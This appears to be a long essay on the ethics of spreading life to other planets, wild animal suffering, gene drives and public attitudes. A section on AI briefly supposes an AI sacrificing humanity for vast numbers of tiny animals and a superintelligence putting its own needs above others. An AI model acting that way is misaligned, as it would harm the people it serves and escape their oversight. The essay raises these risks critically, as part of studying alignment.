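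The fourth step looks like the easiest to dispute. Parents are responsible for their children, but people don't usually blame them for what happens to their descendants ten thousand generations later, and animals on a seeded planet would be far more remote than that. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in a human family each generation takes over responsibility for the next, and a frog can't take responsibility for its tadpoles. Either the senders keep the responsibility or nobody has it. Many of the senders would also want the animals to exist. Tomasik quotes the physicist Claudius Gros, whose Genesis Project would seed other planets, as wanting to give life a "chance to flourish, even if we never see the result". Gros is thinking of life as a whole, and a biosphere can flourish for a billion years even if most of the animals in it don't. O'Brien uses nearly the same words about individual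 creatures.

Human parents also take risks with their children's lives, and most people don't think this is wrong. A baby can't consent to being born or choose who raises it, and it will face illness and grief. If lack of consent were enough to condemn seeding, it would also condemn having children. Some philosophers, most famously David Benatar, accept that conclusion, but the argument would then persuade few other people. O'Brien's standard avoids this problem because most parents can meet it. Parents in times of plague and famine are a harder case, since their children often died young, and it would be harsh to say that they all did wrong. But they were there to feed and nurse their children. The senders of a probe choose to create life they can't help, when they could have kept the probe on the ground.

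### Whether a creature can complain of existing

Another objection is that seeding can't wrong an animal that would never have existed otherwise. A starving hatchling isn't worse off than it would have been without the mission, because it wouldn't have existed. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome, who says of a person that if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Seeding changes both how many creatures live and which ones, so the point applies to every animal on the seeded planet.

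One reply is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Gottlieb imagines one outcome in which ten people all have severe nausea, and another in which ten different people exist and only five have it. The first is surely worse, although no one in it would have been better off in the second. A critic who adds up welfare can likewise call a planet of starving fish a worse outcome without claiming that it is worse for any particular fish.

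O'Brien could reply differently, because someone can fail in a duty to another without making them worse off than if they had never existed. Parents might conceive a child while planning to abandon it on the day it is born. If the child survives and has a barely tolerable life, it may be glad to be alive, but it can still say that its parents owed it more. This seems right, though people who think every wrong must make its victim worse off will disagree.

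The objection also removes one argument for seeding. If existence can't be worse for an animal than never existing, it can't be better either, so supporters couldn't defend seeding as a kindness to the happy animals. Gottlieb describes the views associated with this reasoning as favouring "making people happy, not making happy people", and on the strictest of them, nothing is lost if a planet of contented animals never exists. A supporter who relies on such a view needs another reason to seed, such as the value of life itself.

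### The logger argument

Many people first object that if wild animals have such bad lives that it would be wrong to create more of them elsewhere, we should also get rid of the ones on Earth. They find that conclusion appalling, as nearly everyone does, so they infer that wildlife must be worth having despite the suffering, and that more of it would be worth having too. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this the logger argument, after the "logic of the logger", Tyler John and Jeff Sebo's phrase for the idea that destroying habitats would be good for wild animals. The argument is common in conversation, but apparently nobody has published it in exactly this form.

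The draft replies that killing is different from not creating. Someone can condemn couples who conceive a child intending to abandon it without being committed to killing orphans. There are ordinary reasons not to kill existing animals. Most animals try hard to stay alive, and John and Sebo suggest that exterminating them would harm people's values and habits.

Another objection is that animals seem to want to live, which might suggest that their lives are worth living. A hare runs from a fox, for example. But hares that didn't run left fewer descendants, so natural selection would produce hares that run whether or not they enjoyed their lives. The hare may simply be frightened. If it does want to go on living, that is a good reason not to kill it, but a much weaker reason to create other hares, because a hare that doesn't exist has no desire to live that could be frustrated.

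The difference between killing and not creating doesn't fully answer the logger argument, because people could end wildlife on Earth without killing anything. Suppose a harmless contraceptive could prevent every wild animal from breeding. Within a few decades most of them would have died of the usual causes, and no more would be born. Someone who opposes new biospheres purely because the expected sum is negative has little objection to this in principle. She could object because people need pollinators and fish, or because she is uncertain about the sum. But if she became sure of the sum and could replace the pollinators and fish, she would seem to agree with the logger. So would someone who ranks outcomes by how much extreme agony they contain.

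O'Brien's argument from duty doesn't apply to Earth's wild animals, because humans didn't create them and so never took on a creator's duties to them. (Farm animals are another matter.) A cautious person can also consistently oppose both sterilising the Earth's wildlife and seeding another planet, because each would be an enormous and irreversible step taken without knowing whether wild lives are good or bad.

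The draft accepts that its arguments apply equally to places on Earth where little lives now, such as deserts, polar regions, and dead zones in the sea. If people could fill the Sahara with forest and animals, the severe suffering of many of those animals would be a reason not to. The draft leaves open whether restoring an ecosystem that used to exist is different. Many people would find even this position hard to accept, though it is far from wanting to destroy the Amazon.

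### Opposing new biospheres without condemning nature

Most critics have relied heavily on the claim that suffering outweighs happiness in the wild. Buhler thinks it is reasonable to be agnostic about this, but he doubts that anyone has a good case that wild lives are positive on balance. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* therefore tries to avoid relying on the claim. It argues that wild animals on new worlds don't meet any reasonable standard for creating new beings.

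The draft raises three objections to "more pleasure than suffering" as the standard. It is too permissive, because a creator exposes others to serious harm without their consent and can't undo it. It is too vague, because people who accept it may disagree wildly about how much pleasure offsets a given agony. And nobody has shown that nature meets it, since the evidence that happiness prevails is weak. Others may accept the standard but think that expected values are a poor guide when so little is known, or that a cautious person should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

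People with quite different beliefs can therefore oppose the same project. The first brood, for example, had a total of +202. A pessimist thinks real broods are worse than this. An agnostic doesn't know, and won't risk populating a planet without knowing. Someone who would refuse to create Omelas can accept the +202 and still object that two good lives don't justify 998 deaths, and O'Brien can accept it and object that each hatchling's chances were hopeless. If biologists proved that the total was right, the pessimist and the agnostic would have to reconsider, but the other two could still object.

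The thesis also rests on facts that are easier to establish, such as how many hatchlings reach adulthood, which researchers can count. No one can measure the intensity of a fish's pleasures and pains on one scale, which they would need to do to know whether a population's net welfare is positive. Counting doesn't show how bad it is to starve as a hatchling, or whether very young fish feel anything at all, but it gives some idea of how the good and bad lives are distributed.

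The draft slightly overstates its own contribution by saying that earlier critics all based their core arguments on the claims that suffering outweighs pleasure and that this is decisive. It treats O'Brien's point about a duty to creatures as a side remark, but O'Brien's own summary presents the duties of creators as the article's final argument. Soryl and Sandberg can't both think that only the balance of pleasure and pain matters, because one of them leans towards biocentrism.

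A bigger limitation is that the draft mostly considers whether creating the animals would be in the animals' own interests. Someone could agree that it wouldn't be and still create them to preserve life or benefit humanity. The draft places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the benefits to humanity outweigh the animals' interests. That seems fair when the benefit is a sense of adventure. It is less clear when the alternative is that all life ends with the Sun, because a biocentrist could say just as firmly that the burden lies with those who would let that happen.

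### Where the argument is vulnerable

Supporters of terraforming can avoid the first premise by introducing only plants, if someone stays to manage the planet. *Kurzgesagt’s most recent video promoting the introducing of wild life*, a forum post that criticises a popular science channel, asks why people wouldn't just do that. The writer also considers a world with animals but without hunger, predators or disease, and invites readers to imagine persuading a rhinoceros not to fight over its territory.

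The third premise is the argument's main moral claim, and it is too broad as it stands. Suppose settlers build cities on Mars and a billion people eventually live in them. If one person in a hundred suffers severely at some point, that is ten million people. Yet hardly anyone thinks the settlers would need a special justification for founding the cities. So severe suffering on a large scale can't be enough by itself to require one. The relevant difference seems to be that most of the settlers would have a decent life and someone to help them when things went wrong, while most of the hatchlings would have neither.

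If that is right, the case is strongest against directed panspermia, where the senders can provide no care, and weaker against terraforming, where people present could choose to help. It may not apply at all to a small habitat with a vet and a few dozen well-fed rabbits. O'Brien's duties would still apply there, but the keepers could meet them.

The fourth premise is open to a similar objection, because a civilization able to build a biosphere might also be able to make it good for animals. Horta and Rozas warn against counting on this. Technology that serves humans well can be terrible for animals, as factory farming shows, and moral progress on behalf of animals probably depends on people pressing for it. If people stop pressing because they expect progress anyway, they make it less likely. According to the draft, future people might set out to solve the problem, agree on how to do it,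 and succeed, but nobody has yet produced evidence that they probably will.

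## The case that a powerful civilization would reduce suffering in nature

Wild animals can't vaccinate each other or agree to have fewer young. Natural selection won't relieve their suffering either, because it favours traits that leave more descendants, however those descendants feel. Only a civilization with the right knowledge and tools could relieve wild animal suffering on a large scale, and ours is the only known candidate. Optimists therefore think that if humanity survives and becomes more capable, it could learn to improve animals' lives on Earth and then use what it learned to design any new biospheres. They expect AI to make this work cheap and precise.

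Caring for all wild animals would be very expensive today. *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes* (Sleegers, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 88 billion wild mammals, 100 billion birds and 1,000 trillion fish. Even at one cent per fish, caring for the fish alone would cost $10 trillion a year. Optimists therefore look to methods that spread by themselves and to machines that could do the work of billions of wardens.

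### Vaccines, food and contraception

Some methods already exist. Since the late 1970s, European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes to eat, and fox rabies has disappeared from most of western Europe. They did this to protect people and livestock, but it also spared many foxes a horrible death.

A fox that escapes rabies will still die of something, and this limits what medicine can do. In a stable population, the number of animals $N$ equals the number of births per year $B$ multiplied by the average lifespan $L$:

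$$N = B \times L$$

Suppose a valley has food for 100 deer, and the does bear 40 fawns a year. The average deer lives for 2.5 years. If a vaccine removes one disease but the food supply and the number of births stay the same, the deer die of other causes and their average lifespan can't change. This could still be an improvement if the disease was worse than hunger. Extra food lets the herd grow only until the food runs short again. If the does bear 20 fawns a year instead, the average lifespan doubles to five years and half as many deer die each year.

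Contraception is therefore at least as important as medicine. Managers of some wild horse herds in the United States already dart mares with a contraceptive vaccine. In *Transformative AI and wild animals*, Mal Graham, strategy director of the charity Wild Animal Initiative, counts fertility control among the few areas where research is close to practical use. But darting animals one by one isn't feasible for populations as large as the sea's herring.

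Even the modest methods are rarely used for the sake of animal welfare. Faunalytics' *Understanding The Wild Animal Welfare Movement* reports that, apart from grants by Animal Charity Evaluators, none of the organisations interviewed was funding or carrying out direct measures to help wild animals. The organisations worried that hasty action might harm the animals or put off potential supporters.

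### Changing species with gene drives

Gene editing could reach far more animals, because the animals would pass the changes on to their offspring. In *Editing Nature*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen (2020) argues that this makes gene drives especially worth researching.

An edited gene normally sits on only one of a pair of chromosomes, so each of the animal's young has an even chance of inheriting it. A gene drive raises those odds by pairing the edited gene with a molecular cutter, which cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the edited gene into the gap. The animal now has two copies, so nearly all its young inherit the gene, and the same copying happens in each of them.

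Let $q_n$ be the share of gene copies in generation $n$ that carry the drive. Assume that the copying never fails, that the animals mate at random, and that the gene does its carriers no harm. A parent then passes on an ordinary copy only if both of its copies are ordinary, so

$$1 - q_{n+1} = (1 - q_n)^2$$

A gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1% reaches about 72% after seven generations and over 99% after nine, while an ordinary edit with no effect on survival would on average stay at 1%. The cost of a drive also depends much less on the number of animals, which is why it appeals to people daunted by populations as large as 1,000 trillion fish.

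Johannsen would ideally use gene drives to turn r-strategists, which have many young and give them little care, into K-strategists, which have few and look after them. In a stable population, if a pair of fish has 1,000 hatchlings, about 998 die before breeding. If the pair had only ten and guarded them, about eight would die. That is still a high death rate, but there would be 990 fewer early deaths.

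Brood size and parental care are hard to change because they depend on many genes, and animals that eat hatchlings would lose their food. Johannsen accepts that further drives would have to deal with the side effects, and that the idea may prove impossible. Natural selection is another obstacle. If a mutation stopped the cutter from working in one fish, her descendants would go back to having 1,000 young. They would probably take over again unless the modified fish's extra care made up for their smaller broods.

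By 2020, researchers had used gene drives to spread sterility and resistance to malaria parasites through mosquito populations in the laboratory, but a gene drive that would make fish care for their young is still speculative.

Johannsen thinks gene drives would also respect animals more than conventional management does. Fencing wolves away from deer and rationing births would interfere with the animals forever, whereas a drive harms a few laboratory animals at the start and leaves later generations free. That harm can be serious. In 1985, American researchers gave pigs a human growth hormone gene. All 19 that survived to maturity were sterile, and several had ulcers, arthritis or deformities. Johannsen would begin with insects, which he thinks probably can't feel. In his view, the risks to later subjects are justified only if there is good reason to expect a working drive.

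A gene drive that went wrong in the wild would be harder to contain. Researchers have therefore worked on daisy-chain drives, in which one genetic element drives the next. Nothing drives the first element, so it gradually disappears, followed by the others. This would allow local trials and let countries opt out. But people would have to keep releasing edited animals to cover a continent, which would remove some of the appeal of gene drives.

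Gene drives could also eliminate species. Johannsen opposes this for sentient animals because he thinks a world full of flourishing animals is better than one with very few. He accepts it for parasites that probably feel nothing, such as the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals. Mainly to protect livestock, governments wiped out the screwworm in North America by releasing sterile flies, which also benefited wild mammals. The fly has since spread back into Mexico, so even a successful campaign needs continued work.

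### Changing what animals feel

Another approach would leave an animal's way of life alone and change how it feels. Some philosophers and scientists distinguish the sensation of pain from how much a creature minds it. In two experiments, published in 2002 and 2008, genetically modified mice still sensed pain but minded it less or not at all. Johannsen compares the modification to a permanent painkiller and considers it a second-best option for species whose behaviour nobody can safely change.

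He has several doubts about it. Suffering is memorable, so animals without it might be worse at learning what to avoid. They might also lose some of their capacity for joy, as some people do on anti-anxiety medication. And a life without suffering isn't necessarily good. He therefore suggests a drive that blocks suffering only in the first few weeks of life, when most young animals die. The hatchlings would still die, but they would suffer much less, and the survivors would grow up with normal feelings.

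David Pearce, a philosopher best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, would go much further and replace pain with gradients of well-being. An injured animal would feel less good than usual, but never bad. In terms of Ng's formula for net welfare, Pearce would add a constant $c$ to the animal's feelings at every moment:

$$a_{\text{new}}(t) = a(t) + c$$

Suppose a fox's feelings now range from −8 when it burns its paw to +2 when it is playing. Adding $c = 9$ to each would make the range +1 to +11. The difference would still be ten, so the fox would have a reason to pull its paw out of the fire.

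No one knows whether feelings work like this, and nobody has come close to giving any animal such a mind. Agony may protect animals partly because it is so hard to ignore, and a fox that was mildly happy in the fire might stay too long. If foxes with real pain survived even slightly more often, natural selection would tend to bring the pain back. In a 2016 essay, Pearce proposed gene drives as a way to reduce suffering throughout the living world "cheaply, rapidly and sustainably". Sustainability looks like the hardest part, since someone would have to keep checking for thousands of generations that evolution hadn't undone the change.

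### AI as warden and designer

AI could do much of that checking. Researchers already train AI systems to find particular animal behaviours in hours of video. Graham imagines satellites that track the health of quite small animals, and microphones sensitive enough to record individuals' breathing or heart rates. With enough of this data, researchers might use a model to learn which species live well and to predict how a vaccine or a change in the food supply would affect them. Autonomous machines might then deliver vaccines or contraceptives to the right animals at the right time.

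At the moment, researchers mostly lack knowledge of what the data mean. Graham writes that nobody knows how sentient most wild animals are, or how to measure their welfare if they are sentient. A racing heart could indicate excitement or terror, and to find out which, researchers have to work with real animals and take blood samples. Graham expects AI to speed up this work much less than it speeds up modelling. Future AI systems might therefore be very good at running models of wild welfare before anyone knows what to put into them. According to a reply beneath Graham's essay, there is not yet a clear-cut example of an available tool that predicts the outcome of a conservation measure.

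A new biosphere would give planners more freedom than Earth does. They could use only plants and microbes, or they could add animals that have few young and can live without predators, and control births from the start. Plants and microbes are available now, and small enclosed gardens are much easier to imagine than a living Mars. A stable ecosystem whose only animals are contented ones is speculative, both on Earth and elsewhere.

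The animals would also have to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Graham points out that even if we knew Earth's wild animals had wonderful lives, they might fare badly on another planet, depending on which species people took and what experiments they tried along the way. People who reintroduce animals to habitats on Earth already give little thought to the animals' welfare. So the design with no animals is the only one whose effect on animal welfare we can predict with much confidence, at least while someone is there to keep animals from evolving or arriving later.

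### Why such a civilization might want to help

Concern for wild animals seems to be growing, which is one reason to think a civilization that could do all this would want to. Sleegers and colleagues cite research that found people shifting from seeing wild animals as things for humans to use towards seeing them as part of an extended family that deserves care. They add that this shift may not extend to harms with natural causes, such as parasites.

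Falling cost is a better reason for optimism, because even weak concern can have large effects when helping is cheap. The $10 trillion for the fish is roughly a tenth of the world's annual economic output. If output grew by 3% a year and the cost stayed the same, it would be about 0.5% of output after a century and less than 0.03% after two. People who wouldn't give up a tenth of their income for fish might well give up a few dollars. Graham also suggests that if AI gave most humans a very good life, they might be more willing to think about wild animals.

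But intervening in nature has drawbacks besides the expense. Someone who loves wilderness because nobody manages it loses something when machines start vaccinating wolves, and economic growth won't make that loss smaller. If anything, richer people may care more about wilderness and less about the price of keeping it. Cheap technology would then help them create more wild places as well as relieve the suffering in them.

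The optimists' best answer is that people have few settled attitudes toward nature on new worlds. On Earth, many people think that nature was here first and that its cruelty isn't their doing. Neither thought would apply to a forest newly planted on Mars. Nobody would have childhood memories of it, and no local tradition would call for wolves. Its builders might therefore accept a level of care for its animals that would seem intrusive in the Amazon. But homesick settlers might want it to resemble Earth's forests as closely as possible.

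### Animals on other living planets

If animals have already evolved on other planets, they may be suffering with nobody to help them. A civilization that could travel between stars might find them and treat their diseases, or at least stop the worst parasites. Refusing to leave Earth would mean giving up any chance of helping them.

Phil Torres has argued that colonizing space would risk enormous suffering. In a 2019 reply, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that if humans stayed out of space or went extinct, this would prevent only the suffering they would have caused or spread, and any suffering that already exists elsewhere would continue. On Earth, too, foxes would continue to starve in bad winters for hundreds of millions of years after the last human had died.

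This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks of a universe without humans as peaceful. It doesn't show that expansion would reduce suffering overall, because the same ships that carry rescuers could also carry animals to new planets, where they would suffer. Suppose expansion relieves suffering on two living planets but adds an equal amount on each of five new ones. Total suffering then rises by three planets' worth. For expansion to reduce suffering overall, animals must be fairly common on other planets, the travellers must want to help them, and they must not create many more suffering animals in the process.

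Helping alien animals would also be harder than helping animals on Earth. They might not use DNA, in which case a gene drive designed for fish would be useless, and the rescuers would have to work out from scratch which creatures could feel and what hurt them. The ethics of space exploration currently favours leaving alien life alone. Travellers who followed McKay, Davies and Worden's ban on sending Earth life to inhabited planets might consider it wrong to save an alien herd dying of disease.

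### What people think about intervening in nature

Surveys offer some evidence about whether people would use these powers. In March 2023, Sleegers and colleagues asked 830 people in the United Kingdom about wild animals. About 62% were women and the average age was 39, so the results may not match the views of the country, let alone those of future settlers. According to Faunalytics' *Understanding People’s Attitudes Towards Wild Animal Welfare*, 90% agreed that they care about wild animals in pain, whether the cause is human or natural. Support for intervening in nature was much weaker, averaging 4.32 on a 1-to-7 scale where 4 is neutral.

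The answers varied far more when people considered particular measures. The table gives the average support for each measure and its correlation with how much respondents cared about wild animals. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

| Measure | Average support (out of 7) | Correlation with caring |
|---|---|---|
| Helping in natural disasters | 6.39 | 0.49 |
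| Monitoring and rescuing | 6.00 | 0.50 |
| Vaccinating and healing | 5.65 | 0.46 |
| Providing for basic needs | 5.55 | 0.45 |
| Conducting research | 4.51 | 0.27 |
| Controlling fertility | 4.02 | −0.02 |
| Genetic manipulation | 2.64 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column shows that people who cared more about wild animals were much keener on rescue and vaccination, but no keener on birth control or genetic changes. This is a problem for the optimists because those last two methods could help the most animals, and without birth control the popular ones may do little lasting good. So even if concern for wild animals keeps growing, people may refuse the methods that would matter most. The survey can't show whether this would happen, because it compares people at one time and doesn't follow anyone whose concern increased.

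Respondents also tended to think that wild animals live pleasant lives, with an average score of 5.05. People who believed this more strongly were slightly more concerned about wild animals (a correlation of 0.19) and slightly more willing to intervene (0.18), although advocates for wild animals have often blamed the belief for people's lack of concern. The belief may do more harm when people plan new worlds, because settlers who think that animals thrive without human interference would see little wrong with releasing some on Mars and leaving them alone.

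An American survey found that support for reducing wild animal suffering depends partly on how the proposal is worded. Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering* describes the survey, which asked 1,371 online volunteers whether humanity should reduce wild animal suffering in general, redesign ecosystems, or remove predators and manage their prey. The general idea had the most support at first. Participants then read one of three short arguments for action and answered again. After the arguments about stewardship or active participation, support for the two specific plans rose by roughly 10%, and support for the general idea fell by less than 10%. After the argument about intervention, support for the specific plans rose by only about 5%, and support for the general idea fell by nearly 20%. So people can change their minds about drastic measures, but hearing more about the subject seems to make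 the general idea less attractive.

Scientists may be easier to persuade. Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* asked scholars and students in the life sciences about three research projects. Depending on the question, between just over 60% and just over 90% gave favourable answers. Urban ecology was usually the most popular project, and vaccination also did well. The charity wanted to know which kinds of research had the best chance in universities, so the survey shows support for studying fairly gentle forms of help but doesn't show support for re-engineering species.

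Graham expects the disagreements to intensify once drastic measures become possible. Conservationists, who have much more influence over wildlife than animal advocates, generally want to let nature be, except to save one species from another. Many animal rights advocates also want to leave wild animals alone. For now, all of them can support research on wild animal welfare, because hardly any of it leads to action. If AI produced a list of workable interventions in five years, they would have to decide quickly whether they wanted any of them.

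### Whether anyone could predict the results

Reluctance to intervene can be practical rather than sentimental, because interfering with an ecosystem can easily backfire. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), the philosophers Delon and Purves accept that the suffering of wild animals gives people a reason to prevent it. But they argue that we have no reason to predict that large interventions in ecosystems would reduce suffering rather than make it worse. They apply this argument to two proposals based on gene editing.

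Such a proposal could backfire. For example, a gene drive might make a species of fish in a lake have fewer young. The insects those young used to eat could become more numerous, and other fish with even larger broods might move in to eat the insects. A few decades later, the lake might have more starving hatchlings than before. Another drive could target the new fish, but its effects would be just as hard to foresee.

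One reply is to begin with measures that people can contain or stop. Johannsen would use daisy-chain drives for trials, and he suggests that changing predators might be safer in places where they matter less, such as some islands. This answers part of the worry, because people could learn from a small failure before risking a large one. But ecologists can count fish after a trial much more easily than they can tell whether total suffering has gone down. Even for the rabies baits, it is far from clear whether foxes as a whole suffered less in the decades that followed, because more of them may have survived and later starved.

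Delon and Purves leave open the possibility that the problem will become tractable. They call for models that predict how an intervention would affect biodiversity, ecosystem function and the animals' well-being. Optimists can fairly answer that AI could plausibly help build such models, though for now this is only a hope. Better computers can't supply missing measurements of what a herring feels, and some ecosystems may be so sensitive to small events that even the best model couldn't make reliable long-range forecasts.

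Another reply is that the objection concerns existing ecosystems, and a new world doesn't have one. This works for a planet of plants and microbes, but not for one with animals. If nobody can predict how changing a familiar lake will affect its fish, nobody can predict how fish will fare in a newly created one. The more convinced people are that suffering in nature is intractable, the more reason they have not to create new places where it could occur.

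### What AI would do if it served present preferences

An aligned AI that took the British survey answers literally would rescue animals from fires, vaccinate them and feed them, but it would leave their genes alone and be indifferent to their breeding. With plenty of food and little disease, the populations would grow until something else limited them, and more animals might die each year than before.

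In March 2026, Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, estimated a roughly 30% probability that artificial general intelligence would go well for animals if it went well for humans. His main reason is that people would probably align it with something close to today's average values, which permit a great deal of suffering on farms. He thinks such a system's indifference to animals would be a sign that alignment had worked as intended.

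The estimate is his personal judgement after a few days' work, and it depends on a demanding definition of things going well. The ratio of good to bad experiences among animals, including those in computer simulations, has to be clearly higher than it is today, and the good has to outweigh the bad. An AI that left nature as it is would fail this test, even if wild animals already had good lives. The remaining 70% is therefore not his probability of disaster, but 30% is still a low number from someone who knows the subject well.

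He describes two ways animals might do better. Humans might avoid locking in their present values, giving themselves time to become more concerned about animals. Or animals might benefit by accident, for example if cheap cultivated meat replaced farming. The second possibility would do little for wild animals, because they aren't bred for food.

Under one proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully, rather than on what they want now. In 2023, the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed a sentientist version, which would take into account sentient non-humans as well as humans. A hare's aversion to being eaten would then count directly, even if no human cared about hares.

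If someone counts only humans' wishes because humans are building the AI, the same reasoning might let a small group of programmers count only their own. People who reject that should explain why excluding hares is different. But it is hard to say what a hare would want if it understood ecology, or whether it would still be a hare. A fox's informed wishes would presumably conflict with the hare's. Animals on a planet that nobody has seeded don't exist yet, so an AI would have to decide which ones to create before it could consult their wishes.

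Another difficulty is that animals vastly outnumber humans. If every human and every fish counted equally, humans would make up less than 0.001% of the total. Eckerström Liedholm cites a 2023 warning about a "tyranny of the tiny", in which an AI sacrifices humanity for vast numbers of very small animals. He thinks trying to build strong concern for animals into an AI's basic goals could carry an unacceptable risk of human extinction, and he doubts that anyone could implement an extrapolation scheme at present. Giving each animal less weight than a human would reduce the danger, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

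An AI far more intelligent than humans might also develop its own moral views. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests, with low confidence, that a more conscious being could be more compassionate and care more for weaker species. He has high confidence that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of lesser species. He has no empirical evidence for either claim, and it would be unwise to rely on AI becoming kinder to animals as it becomes more intelligent.

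### How today's language models treat animals

Current AI systems give a rough idea of which values developers are passing on. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė et al., 2025) tested whether models could identify 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals because of their species as speciesist, and whether they judged them morally wrong. The models often recognised speciesism but rarely condemned it, according to a summary in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026). Many people similarly know that chickens suffer but eat them anyway.

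The test has limited use for predicting what AI would do on a new planet. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the statements, and they reflect prejudices common in the English-speaking West. More than half concern animals that people eat, and most of the rest concern hunting, fur and leather. A model could generate objections to all these practices but none to parasitism. Refusing to defend a fur farm is also much easier than judging whether to release deer on Mars.

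Newer tests examine whether a model shows concern for animals without prompting. The MANTA benchmark, published in 2026, hides an animal's interests in an ordinary request, then pressures the model for three rounds to see whether it abandons its position. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* tests the actions of models that can use tools, since a model may express sympathy for bulls and still buy tickets to a bullfight. Testing actions is more relevant to space, where an AI system might order the animal embryos for a new forest as one small step in a settlement plan.

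Developers and governments have paid little attention to animals in their published AI principles. Eckerström Liedholm cites reviews that found only two of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI explicitly mentioned animal welfare. A review of materials from about 70 university courses on the ethics of AI or computing found none that discussed AI's effects on animals, though one covered wildlife preservation. Since the guidelines were reviewed, Anthropic has added a reference to animal welfare to the constitution that sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave.

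He prefers an open-ended reference like this to a fixed rule, such as never helping to plan a meal with meat, because users would resent rigid rules and a model that follows them may learn the wrong lesson. But an open-ended reference leaves much to the judgement of the model and the person instructing it. If a settler asks for a forest with wolves and starving deer, a model that gives animals some weight might mention the deer and suggest giving them a contraceptive, but it would probably still plan the forest if the settler insisted.

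## Whether suffering outweighs happiness in the wild, on Earth and elsewhere

In a stable population, only about two of each pair's young survive to breed, so species that have more young also have more early deaths per survivor. Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, quotes estimates that a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a pigeon 150 chicks, a trout 20,000 fry and an oyster a hundred million young. At those rates, about nine cubs die for each lion that grows up, and about ten thousand fry for each trout. Pessimists about nature rely heavily on this ratio, because the surviving trout would need a remarkably good life to make up for ten thousand bad ones.

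### Working through the numbers

Many young animals die before they can feel anything, so counting every early death would overstate the suffering. Ng (1995) lists the bullfrog as laying 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per brood. If a pair lays 6,000 eggs in its lifetime, and a tenth of the young that die had begun to feel, then about 600 feeling creatures have short lives and two grow up. If those short lives are bad on balance, each surviving adult's life must outweigh about 300 of them for the family as a whole to have more happiness than suffering.

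More generally, let $N$ be the number of eggs, $s$ the share of the dying young that had begun to feel, and $d$ how bad each of those short lives is. The value that each adult's life needs in order to break even is

$$A = \frac{N-2}{2} \times s \times d$$

It helps to measure $d$ against something familiar, such as one good day in an adult frog's life. The table gives the number of good days each adult needs when there are 6,000 eggs.

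| Share of dying young that could feel | Short life as bad as a tenth of a good day | As bad as one good day | As bad as ten good days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| 1% | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| 10% | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

The answers range from a few hours to 82 years. Hardly anyone disputes the multiplication, but nobody knows which row or column is right for a bullfrog. A few pleasant weeks as a frog might be enough to outweigh the tadpoles' suffering if only one dying tadpole in a hundred can feel, but no frog could live long enough to do so if all of them can feel and they suffer intensely as they die.

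The argument is also based on the number of lives rather than their length. If the 600 young live for three days each, they have 1,800 days of experience between them. Two adults that live for five years have about 3,650. Most of the experience in the pond would belong to the adults, although nearly all the frogs die young. If the young live for three weeks instead, they have 12,600 days, and most of the experience is theirs. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* states that the overwhelming majority of sentient wild animals alive at any instant will never reach adulthood. That may be true, but it depends on how long the young live as well as on brood sizes.

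Even if every large wild mammal had a wonderful life, the total wouldn't change much, because fish vastly outnumber them. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a paper on how to value very large populations, gives conservative figures of ten trillion fish, or about a hundred for every wild mammal. Whether suffering outweighs happiness therefore depends mostly on fish and, if they can feel, on insects.

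### Deaths and ordinary days

Some animals die much more slowly than others. Tomasik cites a description of a lioness taking five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra, while some constrictor snakes make their prey unconscious within a minute or two. Birds with salmonellosis may decline over one to three days, with shivering and convulsions. A hatchling swallowed by a bigger fish presumably suffers for less time than one that starves, so $d$ could vary greatly within a single brood.

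Tomasik thinks natural selection puts some limit on how bad an animal's life can be before it starts to die, because an animal disabled by terror or depression doesn't function well. There is no such limit on how bad dying can be, because once death is inevitable, nothing the animal feels can affect how many descendants it leaves.

How much happiness there is to weigh against the suffering depends on how adult animals feel on ordinary days. Fear of predators might spoil many of those days. In experiments that Tomasik cites, mice exposed to a cat for five minutes developed symptoms like those of people with acute stress disorder, and a follow-up study found memory problems nearly four weeks later. But these mice couldn't get away from the cat, while wild mice often have somewhere to run.

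Ng thought that an animal that avoids starvation and mates probably has a good life on balance. He also thought that strong feelings use too much energy to be constant, which would explain why people feel neutral most of the time. If frogs also feel neutral most of the time, a frog would need much longer than 300 days to accumulate 300 good days' worth of happiness.

### Ng's model

Ng also tried to show from natural selection that suffering should outweigh happiness. His model treats feelings as incentives. An animal that succeeds in reproducing gets enjoyment $E$, and one that fails gets suffering $S$. Both feelings use up energy and tissue, and each extra unit of feeling takes more of both than the one before. According to Ng, this is why animals suffer at all, even though the difference between a large pleasure and a small one could in principle motivate them just as well. Moderate pleasure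 and moderate pain create the same difference with less energy and tissue.

Let $n$ be the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds, and let $C_E$ and $C_S$ be the costs of one animal's enjoyment and one animal's suffering. Ng assumes that selection favours the largest contrast, $E(C_E) + S(C_S)$, for a given total cost, $C_E + nC_S$. At the optimum,

$$n\,E'(C_E) = S'(C_S)$$

where the prime marks stand for the extra feeling that a little extra cost would produce. The more animals fail, the more it costs in total to make failure painful. In species with many failures, each failed animal should therefore suffer less than each successful one enjoys itself. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness".

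He concluded that although each failed animal suffers less, there are so many of them that total suffering, $nS$, still exceeds total enjoyment, $E$. He called this the Buddhist Premise, and thought it followed as long as suffering and enjoyment had the same cost curve, with diminishing returns.

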